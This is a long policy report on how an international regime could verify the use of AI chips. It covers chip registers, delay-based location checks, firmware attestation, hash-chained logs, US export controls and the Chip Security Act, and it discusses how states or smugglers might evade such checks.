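# Attestation logs, inspection triggers and escalation in international oversight of AI compute

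## What an international compute oversight regime would check

International compute oversight is a proposed kind of arms control in which states let an outside body check how they use large stocks of AI chips. An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models in data centres, such as the Nvidia H100. Data centres hold chips of many kinds and generations, so analysts measure their combined capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. As of early December 2026, no international body does this checking. The idea exists in treaty drafts, research papers and some prototypes, and a few of the necessary components already operate under national export controls.

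### Why chips

A finished AI model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it. The same is true of the code and most of the data behind it. Chips are harder to copy and harder to hide. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, makes this argument. It gives the views of the independent scientists who advise the UN, which are not necessarily the UN's own.

Training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, takes an enormous amount of computation, which has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, so a developer cannot do without the hardware. Hardware on that scale fills large buildings, and observers can detect it. Chips are also excludable, meaning that a supplier can refuse to sell them, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Inspectors can count chips and measure how many operations a second they perform. A single company,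 TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, so a regime would need the cooperation of fewer parties. The scientists also give another reason to check hardware, which is that techniques for reading a model's inner workings are still too weak to prove much about the model to an outsider.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that tracking chips would be less intrusive than tracking electricity or algorithms, because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up too little space. It is a working paper from the research institute RAND and has not had formal peer review.

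Outsiders know how many frontier AI chips exist and who owns most of them, but they know far fewer of the addresses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by Epoch AI, a research organisation, of 20.2 million such chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them but identified the buildings for only 15 percent, in a search that focused on large sites. Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A regime would therefore have to get most of the addresses from the owners.

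### What an agreement might limit

Proposals for international compute oversight usually focus on checking training runs. Researchers measure a run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and an agreement could forbid runs above a set number of FLOP or require approval for them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists two violations that inspectors would need to detect: a training run that exceeds the threshold or lacks a licence, and a data centre that exceeds an agreed limit on its computing capacity or networking. The paper reports that the most powerful systems of 2024 had taken about 10^25 FLOP to train. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, it will grow tenfold in about twenty months, so any threshold written into a treaty will soon be out of date.

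Baker and colleagues list other kinds of rule that would need much the same checks, including duties to test large models for security risks, to halt work on a model whose risks are unmanageable, and to disclose which models exist. To check compliance with any of these, inspectors must first establish which models, data and code the chips worked on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) extends the approach to limits on research, such as restrictions on machine-generated training data, though checks on monitored chips cannot detect work in a small secret data centre.

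Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals, including a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation. Seven of the eight contain a registry of chip locations. Six provide for challenge inspections, short-notice visits to a suspected site, whether or not the site has been declared. Only four require an authority's approval before training, so the proposals agree more on monitoring chips than on requiring permission to use them.

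A FLOP threshold is a rough proxy for danger. Baker and colleagues concede that such a rule may miss the harmful capabilities that policymakers care about. Better chips and algorithms also make violations easier every year, and Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a fixed amount of compute out of reach indefinitely. They envisage oversight of the leading edge of AI, so that states understand the newest capabilities and can use them for defence before those capabilities spread.

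A hypothetical state has declared all of its 100,000 H100-equivalents, which are split evenly across 20 sites. It belongs to an agreement that requires advance approval for any training run above 10^26 FLOP. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a real job gets 40 percent of that, one site would need about 19 months to reach the threshold, five sites working together would need just under four months, and all 20 would need about 29 days.

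This case is hard for inspectors because each site is about half the size that satellites reliably find, and a forbidden run would most likely link several sites. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that developers can train across sites without losing much efficiency, though this is partly an open engineering question. The assumption is one of four that are deliberately pessimistic, and it means that a regime has to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

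### Two parties and four questions

The literature takes the terms "Prover" and "Verifier" from computer security. The Prover is the state or company that has the chips and wants to show that it complies, whether or not it does. The Verifier is the body that checks. It could be an international secretariat modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), or another state, as when the United States and the Soviet Union verified each other's nuclear arms reductions. States often hold both roles. Harack and colleagues point out that under some agreements each party has to demonstrate its own compliance while checking everyone else's. Engineers use the same terms. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the Prover operates a computing cluster and has to show the Verifier that no undeclared workload (any job the chips perform) ran on it.

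The work starts from a Declaration, the Prover's own statement of what chips it has, where they are and what it uses them for. Baker and colleagues break the Verifier's task into four questions, which the invented state can illustrate:

1. Did the declared workloads run as claimed? The state might report a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP that really took three times as many.
2. Do the declared workloads have the properties that the rules require? A Declaration can be perfectly honest and still describe a violation, such as a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP that nobody approved.
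3. Are the known data centres doing anything undeclared? Several of the 20 sites might give part of their time to a job that appears in no Declaration.
4. Is there a large hidden stock of chips? This could be a twenty-first site, or a closed hall inside one of the 20.

If the Verifier gets satisfactory and true answers to all four, it follows that no large-scale violation took place. "Large-scale" here means the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude smaller uses, since checking them would require more precise methods and could intrude on less powerful clusters and even consumer hardware.

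This kind of regime is about as effective as its weakest check. Suppose the Verifier would catch a false report of a training run nine times in ten, but a hidden site only three times in ten. A state that wants to cheat will hide a site, so the regime's real detection rate is three in ten, however much money went into the other checks. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the detection of hidden sites to be the weak point. As the compute needed for a violation shrinks, hidden sites get smaller and harder to tell from ordinary buildings, whereas the monitoring of chips already under control holds up much better. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not legal or political friction.

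A state could also evade detection by splitting a training run between declared and hidden chips. The invented state could do 6 × 10^25 FLOP of unreported training on declared chips and another 6 × 10^25 on hidden ones, keeping each part below the threshold even though the total exceeds it. Baker and colleagues suggest adding a buffer by having the Verifier look for violations at, say, half the official threshold in each category.

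Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power draw. The three human layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. Each layer, if fully built, could address all four questions independently, so the regime could survive the failure of one. But Baker and colleagues judge that a determined Prover could probably get round the technical layers until substantial research and development has taken place, and that the effectiveness of the human layers is unclear.

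### From Register to response

In the invented case, the state's Declaration goes into the Verifier's Register, which lists each declared chip's identity, owner and location. Each chip then issues attestations, signed statements about its identity and the firmware it runs (the low-level software that controls the hardware). Others can check the signatures. The attestation log records these statements in order and is designed so that later changes or gaps are visible.

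The log comes from the Prover's own hardware, so the Verifier also wants evidence from outside that hardware. One outside check is the compute balance, which compares an estimate of the computation the chips did with the computation the Prover declared. If power measurements at one site point to 30 percent more computation than the Declaration accounts for, the gap is an anomaly only if an agreed rule requires the Prover to explain a gap of that size. Otherwise, the parties can only argue about it.

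An anomaly may have a mundane explanation, such as a faulty meter or a job that crashed and ran twice. A sensible Verifier therefore moves to enhanced scrutiny before making any accusation. At this stage it asks more questions and gets more data and access than the routine allows. If doubts remain, inspectors visit, at short notice if necessary. The next steps are a finding on whether the state complied and, if it did not, a response. Different bodies may well handle these two steps. The IAEA, for example, verifies compliance and refers apparent non-compliance to states for enforcement, chiefly through the UN Security Council.

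The literature on AI verification has no settled term for this stage, which this report calls "enhanced scrutiny". Baker and colleagues describe something close to it as a series of increasingly costly options for a Verifier with ambiguous evidence. It can request clarification, carry out a focused investigation, demand more intrusive measures in a narrow area, demand that a cluster pause for a time, or impose partial penalties. The last two look like punishment even though no one has yet established a violation, so a treaty would have to define the boundary between inquiry and sanction.

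### What exists in December 2026

The checks in force are national. The US Commerce Department controls exports of advanced AI chips through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). On 16 November 2026 the department tightened the limits on China again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the best chip China may buy under licence is still Nvidia's H200.

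These controls already include parts of the chain from Register to response. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that data centres with a special approved status, called Data Center Validated End Users, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. This resembles a small Register, though it serves one government. The paper also describes BIS as having a relatively small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully close the gap. They propose that exporters and accredited auditors do much of the checking, and they think the same methods could one day serve an international agreement.

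Companies have added some measures voluntarily. Nvidia has a tool that lets owners track their chips. At the end of September, President Trump unveiled a voluntary safety pact (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026) after meeting executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, among others.

Governments have so far done little more than talk to each other. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, using the Trump administration's name for AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two sides had also discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi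 meeting* (2026). The accord in that headline is between the United States and nine partners, not including China, and deals with supply chain security, including the smuggling of AI technology. Its two areas are sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and neither covers what the signatories compute.

Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and Bessent described no provision for counting or inspecting chips. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

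New proposals are still appearing. In the same month, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argued for constraints on frontier development that outsiders could verify and audit. But even governments that wanted a full regime could not have one running next year. Harack and colleagues judge that regulation of data-centre computations would be unverifiable if states implemented it today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states, and these vary much more widely. Optimists said it could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists said it was impossible.

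## The chip register and location checks

The Register is the part of the regime closest to ordinary practice, because companies already keep stock lists of expensive equipment. A Verifier needs more from such a list than an owner does. Each entry must correspond to one physical chip, and no chip may be removed without a reason that someone else has checked. Bookkeeping and control over shipments do much to ensure this. Confirming that a chip is at its stated address also requires a measurement, and the one governments and chipmakers have taken up is the time the chip takes to answer a signal.

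### What the register holds

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, would set up an International Superintelligence Agency as the Verifier. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each member state would have to give the agency a register of its "covered chip clusters", meaning any chips in one place or on one network with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, the connections between them, and a serial number or other unique identifier "where available". States would have to update it at least every 90 days. The draft describes many of its numbers as best guesses.

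The words "where available" could weaken the whole list. Suppose the hypothetical state from the previous section, with 5,000 H100s at each of 20 sites, reports only quantities. Inspectors who count 5,000 chips at one site on Monday and 5,000 at another on Thursday cannot tell whether some of the chips were moved from the first site to the second in between, while the second site's own chips were in use elsewhere. If every chip has a unique identity, inspectors can tell when they have counted the same chip twice. A printed serial number is easy to copy, which is one reason to rely on a secret key inside the chip instead.

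Once each chip has an identity, the Verifier can calculate how many chips each site should have: the number at the last update, plus arrivals, minus departures, minus chips the Verifier has certified as destroyed. If a site in the invented state starts a quarter with 5,000 chips, receives 400, sends away 150 and destroys 20 under supervision, it must be able to show 5,230, including any broken chips in storage.

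The draft treaty treats broken, surplus and retired chips as working until the agency certifies their destruction, and it forbids states to destroy chips unsupervised or to salvage parts without permission. Without these rules, the easiest way to remove chips from the register would be to declare them broken. If the invented state could write off 5 percent of its chips a year on its own word, it could remove 5,000 each year, as many as it has at a whole site.

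States would also have to announce any planned transfer of chips, at home or abroad, at least 14 days ahead, and could not proceed unless the agency had the chance to observe it. This rule probably matters more than the quarterly update. Half of the invented state's chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days, so the state could in principle move them after one update, use them for the forbidden run and return them before the next.

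The draft lets states report emergency transfers after the fact instead of giving advance notice, but it has no separate rule for repairs. Returning a faulty board to the manufacturer therefore seems to require the same two weeks' notice as a sale. Operators with thousands of chips per site would want a faster way to replace faulty boards, perhaps from a stock of registered spares that inspectors keep under seal.

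The November 2025 version of the proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has the same limit of 16 H100-equivalents. It explains that a state's own list would not be enough, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Intelligence agencies and domestic police would therefore help to locate existing chips, using supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and other sources. The 120-day register would in effect be an initial claim for other states to check.

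### From the factory to the data centre

New chips are much easier to register than old ones, because so few companies make them. The notes to the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It list the bottlenecks. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and probably only two or three plants can run the production process that most of them need. Two or three companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packed next to the processor. Only ASML, of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. AI chips are also easy to tell from phone chips by their large memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

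Under the draft treaty, the agency would track AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging, assembly and sale until they are running in a declared cluster. Any plant where such tracking proved impossible would have to stop making AI chips.

US export rules already apply at the factory stage, though for a different purpose. Since 19 November 2026, chip fabricators and packaging companies have needed a licence to transfer certain advanced chips whose designer is not approved or authorised, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. This gives the regulator control over these chips before they ship, but it does not create a register of them. The same rule abolished the Validated End-User status for data centres, and with it the inventory logs mentioned in the previous section.

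It is harder to track who holds the chips once they leave the factory. Other companies typically assemble Nvidia's chips into servers and sell them to the final customer. In Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025), Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), said that a server company may sell to a buyer it believes is legitimate but who is actually in China.

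Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* how chips are usually smuggled into China. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Without checks after import, a register would be correct on the day the chips arrived but would later list an owner that no longer exists.

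US prosecutors have brought cases that fit this pattern, including two reported in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In November 2025, the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals over shipments through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, and in March 2026 it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. These are accusations. The total scale of smuggling is unclear. *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers, May 2025) put it at tens of thousands of chips a year, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together.

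Shipping papers do little to settle the matter. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* summarises a search of trade and procurement records by C4ADS, a US nonprofit. C4ADS found 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips that had travelled through Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025, which would be several hundred more at a similar price. Some of the records had no weight or freight cost, and some had suspiciously round values. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents name explicitly, and it considers shell companies a larger route than either the institutions' purchases or the Southeast Asian shipments. Even so, hundreds of traceable chips is far fewer than hundreds of thousands, and a register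 that relied on such papers would miss most of the chips it was supposed to track.

### How a delay bounds a distance

A location check asks the chip itself. The method that most proposals favour works like this:

1. The Verifier sets up a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place.
2. The landmark sends the chip a challenge containing a new random number, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the reply.
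4. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to the chip in the register.
5. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The random number has to be new each time. Otherwise, someone could record an old reply and play it back from a computer close to the landmark.

The conversion depends on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

d ≤ v × t / 2

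Here d is the distance between landmark and chip, v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. The formula divides by two because the signal covers the distance twice. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply after 1 millisecond puts the chip within 150 km of the landmark. Signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which would lower the bound to about 100 km. A cautious Verifier would use the larger figure, since an owner could have a radio link faster than fibre.

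The chip is nearly always closer than the bound, because cables take detours, and network equipment and the signature add delay. An owner can make a chip appear farther away by adding delay, but has no way to reduce the delay and make it appear nearer than it is. The method therefore shows where a chip cannot be. Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong are about 2,500 km apart, so a round trip takes almost 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid reply after 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,200 km and cannot be in Hong Kong. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip might be in Hong Kong, or it might be near the landmark on a slow connection.

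Repeating the test tightens the estimate because only the fastest reply counts. Using several landmarks narrows the location to the area where their circles overlap, though this is still too large to identify an address. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but Transformer notes that its signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

The test shows only where the chip's key is. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A small device near the landmark could then answer in the chip's place while the chip ran in another country. They propose recognising each chip by the peculiarities of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, so it is too early to rely on the method for a register of millions.

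A chip without power cannot respond to a location check. Avellar and Grunewald note that delay-based checks offer limited visibility during shipping and warehousing, and Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. The register can help by recording the date by which a chip should be running at its new site. If the chip does not respond after that date, there is reason to ask where it is. Without such an entry, nobody would be expecting a response. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore suggests combining delay-based checks with a central chip registry. The November 2025 agreement raises a related concern that owners of chips whose whereabouts are unknown could decline to install the firmware that makes remote checks possible.

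None of this is expensive. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the upper figure is only the price of about 400 H100s. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless most landmarks run on existing servers, as they did in a demonstration with H100s that used Google's cloud.

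### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The nearest thing to such a system in commercial use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia announced this opt-in service in December 2025 for data-centre operators who want to monitor their GPUs, the type of AI chip it makes. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on the machines that hold the GPUs. According to Nvidia, the agent reports the GPU inventory, power use, temperature and errors to the company's cloud service. It cannot change anything on the machine, and its code is public.

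The software estimates a GPU's location from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, TechInformed reported, citing Reuters. It also runs daily integrity checks in which each GPU signs evidence about its configuration. These checks work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The software monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, without these checks, so a Fleet Intelligence inventory of H100s offers weaker proof of the chips' identity.

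Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is equivalent to only about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some customers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that certain cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also check customer sites after delivery. Nvidia announced the changes in the same week that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions in Congress about how its chips had reached China. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reported that Nvidia has not disclosed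 any penalties for customers who do not comply.

The arrangement should catch cases where a customer is careless or has had chips stolen. A customer who intends to divert chips could simply never install the agent on those machines. Whether that works depends on whether Nvidia compares the chips it shipped with the chips that report in.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon turn some of this into law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to make exports of advanced AI chips conditional on some way to track where the chips are or to check the buyer's stock of them. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a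 century, so in early December 2026 the Act was very likely to become law but had not yet done so.

The Act may not lead to delay-based checks at all, because the Commerce Department chooses the mechanism. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among several acceptable mechanisms. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a site with warning of an audit can move chips beforehand, which seems right. The March text also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill.

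The Act would require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. The Act would not give anyone the power to switch off a diverted chip. Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online.

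In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives responded to the technical questions in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the remark.

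Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Alphabet uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to two people cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Nvidia now requires some of its customers to use a tracking tool. These examples are strong evidence that tracking a cooperative customer's chips is feasible.

The complaint that location checks are untested is fairer, at least where the owner is trying to cheat. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a smuggler with a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*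 objects that attackers could exploit the new location features. That risk depends on the design, since a periodic audit adds nothing to the chip and a signed reply can use a key already on it.

In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET concluded that the signal-based method was the cheapest option, according to Infobae, which also drew on MIT Technology Review. The same reporting describes it as the hardest to evade, ahead of site inspections and sworn statements by companies. If both judgements hold up, the Commerce Department would have little reason to settle for sworn statements.

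### When the tracked party is a state

If an international agreement adopted these methods from export controls, the physics would be the same, but the task would change in several ways.

An exporter mostly wants to know whether a chip is in the wrong country, and locating it to within several hundred kilometres is often enough for that. Under an agreement between states, the chips are allowed to be in the country, and the Verifier wants to know whether they are in the declared building or in an undeclared one, possibly in the same city.

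An agreement would also have to cover the very large number of chips that stay in the United States, whereas the Chip Security Act applies only to those that leave. China would be very unlikely to accept a register of American chips that an American company keeps, with checks that run through the same company's servers. Chips from Chinese makers such as Huawei would need their own keys and landmarks, and other states would have to trust these.

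A state is also a much stronger opponent than a smuggler. A smuggling ring has to deceive customs officers and may give up if faking locations costs more than the chips will earn. A government commands the customs officers, controls the networks between landmark and chip, and can have a well-equipped laboratory try to extract keys. Nvidia can threaten to stop future deliveries to a cloud provider, but that would mean little to a state that already has the chips it needs for a forbidden training run. The argument that nobody would bother to fake thousands of locations is therefore weaker for a state, which might consider it worth the effort.

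A Verifier could place its landmarks inside the declared data centres, so that cable length hardly matters. The main source of error would then be the time the chip takes to sign its reply. If signing takes 1 millisecond, the check can only show that the chip is within 150 km, even if it is in the next room. The Verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but a state that found a way to sign faster could then move the chip and still pass. Remote checks between states can therefore confirm which region a chip is in, but people on site will probably have to confirm the building.

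## How a chip attests and how its log is protected

In a location check, a chip signs a random number while the Verifier times the reply. Attestation uses much the same exchange to find out which firmware the chip runs, but the timing hardly matters. Cloud customers already do this with Nvidia's chips before they send confidential data to a rented server, and for them one successful check may be enough. An oversight regime would have to repeat the check on every registered chip, for years, and keep the results in a log that the chips' owner could not rewrite without being detected. Such logs are routine in other parts of computing.

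### One attestation, step by step

Attestation depends on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from data of any length. Changing a single letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash under the methods in common use. Two parties can therefore compare hashes to check whether they hold the same file, without showing each other the file. A digital signature shows who produced a piece of data. The signer makes it with a secret private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

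*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reconstructs the procedure for Nvidia's chips, partly from patents and driver code, because Nvidia keeps much of the design secret. In outline, it works like this:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into the chip's fuses. Every chip has a different key, and nobody can change it later. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
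2. When the chip starts, permanent code inside it checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. Each piece then checks the next. This is secure boot, and its purpose is to stop the chip from running firmware that Nvidia has not signed.
3. The chip measures its firmware, which means that it computes hashes of it. It mixes some of these measurements with its fused secret to produce a second key, the attestation key.
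4. The Verifier sends a fresh random number, as in a location check.
5. The chip returns a report with 64 measurement records and signs it with the attestation key.
6. The Verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the chip up to Nvidia's root certificate, for which it uses its own copy. It also asks Nvidia whether any of the certificates have been revoked.
7. The Verifier checks the signature on the report and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. If one of them does not match, the chip fails.

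The fused key and the permanent start-up code form the chip's root of trust. Every other check relies on them, and no lower layer can verify them. The list of approved values matters almost as much. Nvidia publishes its list through a service that anyone can query, according to the wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body. States would have to agree on who writes the list and who signs the firmware.

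A valid signature does not show that firmware is recent. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that AI chips log traces of their activity for inspectors, but notes that chipmakers may have already signed firmware versions that lack logging. An owner could reinstall such a version and it would pass secure boot. The chip therefore needs rollback protection, which blocks firmware older than a set version. An owner might also wait until just before an inspection to install the logging firmware, so Shavit suggests that chips attest at an earlier date that it is installed.

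Baker and colleagues add that an owner must not be able to secretly disable secure boot, including by turning it off if the manufacturer made it optional.

### What a passed check proves

A passed check shows that a particular genuine chip was running particular firmware at the time of the Verifier's request, but not what the chip was computing. The report would look the same for a climate model and a forbidden training run, because the same firmware can run both.

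Attestation can cover somewhat more than firmware. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that hide data even from the machine's owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that, with these features, the main processor also signs a measurement of the software that a virtual machine loads at launch. A Verifier could use this to confirm that the machine started with a standard training package, but not to distinguish a small permitted run from a large forbidden one, since both would use the same package.

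The check does not establish where the chip is, either. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) says this of manufacturers' schemes in general, and adds that they require trust in the manufacturer's keys. An owner could pass the Verifier's challenge to a genuine chip in another machine and present that chip's answer as local. Nvidia engineers Rob Nertney and Spencer Gilson listed such relay and substitution attacks among the open problems in the summary of a conference talk in June (Nertney and Gilson (2026)).

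For oversight, attestation is useful mainly because it makes other records credible. Suppose approved firmware always records certain traces of a chip's work, such as weight snapshots. If the Verifier knows from attestation that the chip ran approved firmware, it has a reason to believe the traces. Without attestation, it would have to rely on the owner's claim that they are accurate.

### What chips support in 2026

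Attestation is an ordinary commercial feature of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Red Hat (2026), a software company, listed the Hopper and Blackwell generations as supported in May 2026, with Rubin to follow. The H100 can also attest, although Fleet Intelligence leaves it out of its integrity checks. Baker and colleagues report that Huawei, Graphcore and Google had also built or announced versions of confidential computing by 2025.

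Confidential computing now supports work across several GPUs, though papers on compute governance have often treated it as limited to one chip at a time. As late as April 2026, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, wrote that it did not yet support multi-GPU work, citing an earlier paper.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the direct links between H100s are unprotected. But Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows eight H100s and the four switches between them passing attestation in one procedure. In PPCIE mode, one customer gets the whole group of chips and treats the links inside it as private. Blackwell encrypts the links, so several customers can share a server.

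Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested sharing on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Two separate groups of four passed attestation at the same time, but a software fault prevented a test workload on all eight together. They also found that a customer could verify neither the software that sets up the switches nor the routing tables that direct traffic between chips. This is an important gap for a Verifier that wants proof of which chips worked together.

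Nvidia says its newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential computing across a full rack of 72 GPUs. Nertney and Gilson's summary also mentions a solution for several machines, but it still calls it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system.

Even a full rack is much smaller than a training cluster. Each site in the invented state has 5,000 H100s, in 625 servers of eight. This is a limited problem for an attestation log, because the Verifier can check each server separately and add up the results. The Verifier does need joint attestation to show how the chips were connected, or to protect a computation spread across them.

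Performance could be a bigger obstacle. Yin and Wang found that the B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8 percent of its normal speed in confidential mode, but systems serving language models lost 13 to 27 percent of their throughput. The loss came from moving data between the main processor and the GPU. Changing one setting recovered 57 percent of the loss in one type of workload. These are mostly single measurements, and they were taken while running finished models rather than training them.

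Few owners would accept a loss of that size just to keep a log. But a log needs only the signed reports, not the secrecy. Nertney and Gilson say that Nvidia is extending attestation beyond confidential computing, including to Fleet Intelligence. If that works well, owners may avoid the loss entirely.

### Linking the entries

A chip's owner could delete unfavorable reports even if every report is signed, so signatures alone don't make a log reliable. The usual remedy is to number the entries and include each entry's hash in the next, forming a hash chain. The table shows a made-up example of one chip's log for a day, with hashes shortened to four characters.

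| No. | Time | Result | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00:00 | Approved firmware | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 06:00 | Approved firmware | 7c1e | a940 |
| 3 | 12:00 | Firmware not on the approved list | a940 | 35fb |
| 4 | 18:00 | Approved firmware | 35fb | d208 |

The chip signs every entry, and each entry's hash covers the whole entry, including the previous entry's hash. After the last entry, the owner deposits d208 with the Verifier.

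Suppose the owner wants to hide entry 3. If the owner deletes it, the numbers jump from 2 to 4, and entry 4 refers to 35fb although the entry now before it has the hash a940. If the owner instead changes the result to "Approved firmware", the hash of entry 3 changes, perhaps to 61c9, but entry 4 still refers to 35fb. The chip's signature on entry 3 also no longer matches the entry.

An owner who had extracted the chip's private key could rewrite entries 3 and 4 and sign both again. The new chain would be internally consistent, but its final hash, say 0b77, would not match the d208 that the Verifier already has.

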